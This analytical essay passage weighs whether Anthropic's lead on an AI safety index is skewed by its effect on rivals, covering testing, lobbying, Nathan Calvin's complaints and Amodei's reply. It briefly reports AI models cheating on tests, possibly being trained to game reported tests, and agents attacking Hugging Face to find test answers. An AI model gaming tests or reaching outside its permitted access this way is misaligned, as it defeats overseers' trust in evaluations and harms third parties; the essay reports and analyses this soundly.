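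For testing before release, racing is more likely to dominate, at least at OpenAI. The index may not reflect this because the reviewers judged mainly what companies had documented, and a company can run a wide range of tests in a hurry. They praised OpenAI for covering more risks than any other company. But OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers had finished only after it had been using the model widely internally. If racing made OpenAI's testing worse, the correction would widen OpenAI's lead in this domain.

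The norm effect may be growing here. Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), although people still question how good the science is and how independent the evaluators are. Either company could be following the other, or both could be responding to the same accidents.

Racing very likely dominates for release timing, since OpenAI brought forward the launch of ChatGPT because of a rumor about Anthropic. But none of the 37 indicators measures release speed, so this effect barely affects the index's gap. A rating that rewarded delays would be more biased by it. Such a rating would credit Anthropic for holding back its Mythos models from February to June 2026, and that credit would look larger next to a rival that had rushed because of Anthropic.

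Companies can also slow down for their own reasons. After a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results (Cotra, 2026, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Each company had trouble with its own models, so neither needed the other's example to slow down.

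For model behavior, the norm effect is slightly more likely to dominate. The UK testers thought that cheating depends largely on how a company trains a model, and rivals can copy training methods that Anthropic publishes. In August 2026, as InternetUA notes, Anthropic published evidence that models which learn to cheat during training later misbehave in more serious ways. That gave every developer a reason to discourage cheating, but OpenAI already had a stronger one because its own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July while looking for the answers to a test. Racing could have the opposite effect if hurried companies reward results without checking how a model got them.

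Differences between one company's own models make both effects hard to see. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, a change three times as large as the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A low rate also may not reflect good behavior. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the tests the companies report. Private test items like Gray Swan's make such gaming less likely, but a model can still learn to recognize the kind of task.

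Lobbying is the hardest to judge. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's engagement with lawmakers was generally positive and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were more hostile. They singled out OpenAI for opposing SB 53 and for reversing its position on an Illinois bill within a month. Anthropic might have provoked some of this opposition, because a rival has more reason to fight a law that a well-funded company supports. But OpenAI had its own commercial reasons to oppose regulation.

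If Anthropic did provoke its rivals' lobbying, the contamination would shift its lead in opposite directions on transparency and lobbying. The law makes rivals publish more about their risks, which narrows Anthropic's lead on transparency. Anthropic's lead on lobbying grows because the rivals' campaign against the law makes them look worse. An average of the two criteria might show no change in the lead even though Anthropic had affected both.

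### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Written verdicts can use baselines that ratings don't. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticized Anthropic's response to the leak of an AI safety bill it had drafted. Mowshowitz sets out the nine items on Calvin's list of complaints about the company. Four concern its expansion:

- a team to design its own chips
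- computing deals worth $500 billion
- heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research
- Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks

Two more concern policy. Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and it was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. The last three concern public statements and dealings with Washington, including the draft bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law.

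Calvin's baseline is what Anthropic says it stands for. That comparison includes no rival, so r and n can't bias it. They matter if Calvin also objects that the expansion makes the world more dangerous, because some of that danger would come from rivals speeding up in response. A larger r would then make the objection more serious.

Amodei replied on October 21 with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. They include its work on SB 53, a bill he said Anthropic had wanted to be stronger, its strict filters against biological weapons, the Mythos delay and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. He called the four items about expansion ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the other three better.

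Amodei's baseline is a more profit-minded Anthropic, which would have kept the money and the lead. Rivals affect how large a sacrifice looks even in this comparison, which also seems to leave them out. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, which would use up a third of a twelve-month lead but two thirds of a six-month lead. If Anthropic had spurred its rivals to catch up, the same delay would count as a bigger sacrifice. Constantin reported that by October, Anthropic itself said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

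A costly decision is good evidence that Anthropic cares about something besides profit, but weak evidence for Amodei's further claim that such decisions "raise the bar for the entire industry". That claim is about n, and a company can make large sacrifices that nobody copies. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions cost Anthropic a good deal, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left it little choice. If so, an ordinary company might have done the same in those cases, and the decisions are weaker evidence about Anthropic's mission.

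### Best available and still insufficient

Mowshowitz's verdict is that a lab can be the best of the alternatives and still not good enough. Only the claim that it is the best depends on a comparison with rivals. That claim needs correcting if "best" is meant to say that Anthropic's mission has made it better than an ordinary company, and the correction could then make Anthropic look either better or worse.

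Whether Anthropic is good enough depends on how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz thinks the company looks great to people who believe its current approaches can solve the problem, and that things look grim for everyone if they can't. The Future of Life Institute's panel ranked Anthropic first among the companies it assessed, but one reviewer called its plan for avoiding a loss of control "sensible but entirely inadequate".

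Anthropic may also have affected how hard the problem is. If it sped up its rivals and so left less time to solve it, Anthropic's own efforts became less adequate even though they hadn't changed, and comparing care scores wouldn't reveal this.

### OpenAI or no lab at all

People on internet forums about AI risk also argue about the baseline. Some compare Anthropic with OpenAI, and others compare it with having no such lab. Which comparison is reasonable depends on whether a similar company would otherwise have done Anthropic's work (the replacement assumption).

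The choice of comparison also determines whether to remove contamination. The terms r and n are errors to remove from a comparison with OpenAI, but they are part of the result when comparing the world with Anthropic to the world without it.

The Institute's scores show roughly how much the choice of baseline matters. Converted to a 100-point scale, Anthropic scores 62 and OpenAI 53. Suppose again that Anthropic does 30% of the industry's work, and measure harm as before by how far each company falls short of 100. This leaves aside the benefits of Anthropic's products. If a company like OpenAI would have replaced Anthropic, Anthropic's existence does good unless r exceeds n by about 3 points. If nobody would have replaced it, r is larger, and its existence does good only if n exceeds r by about 16 points.

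Switching baselines therefore moves the break-even point by 19 points, while the evidence suggests that Anthropic changed its rivals by only a few points. Two people could agree about r and n and still reach opposite verdicts. If r and n cancel out, the verdict depends on how much of Anthropic's work other companies would have done. It favors Anthropic if companies as careful as OpenAI would have done more than about 81% of that work, or if companies like xAI would have done more than about 45%.
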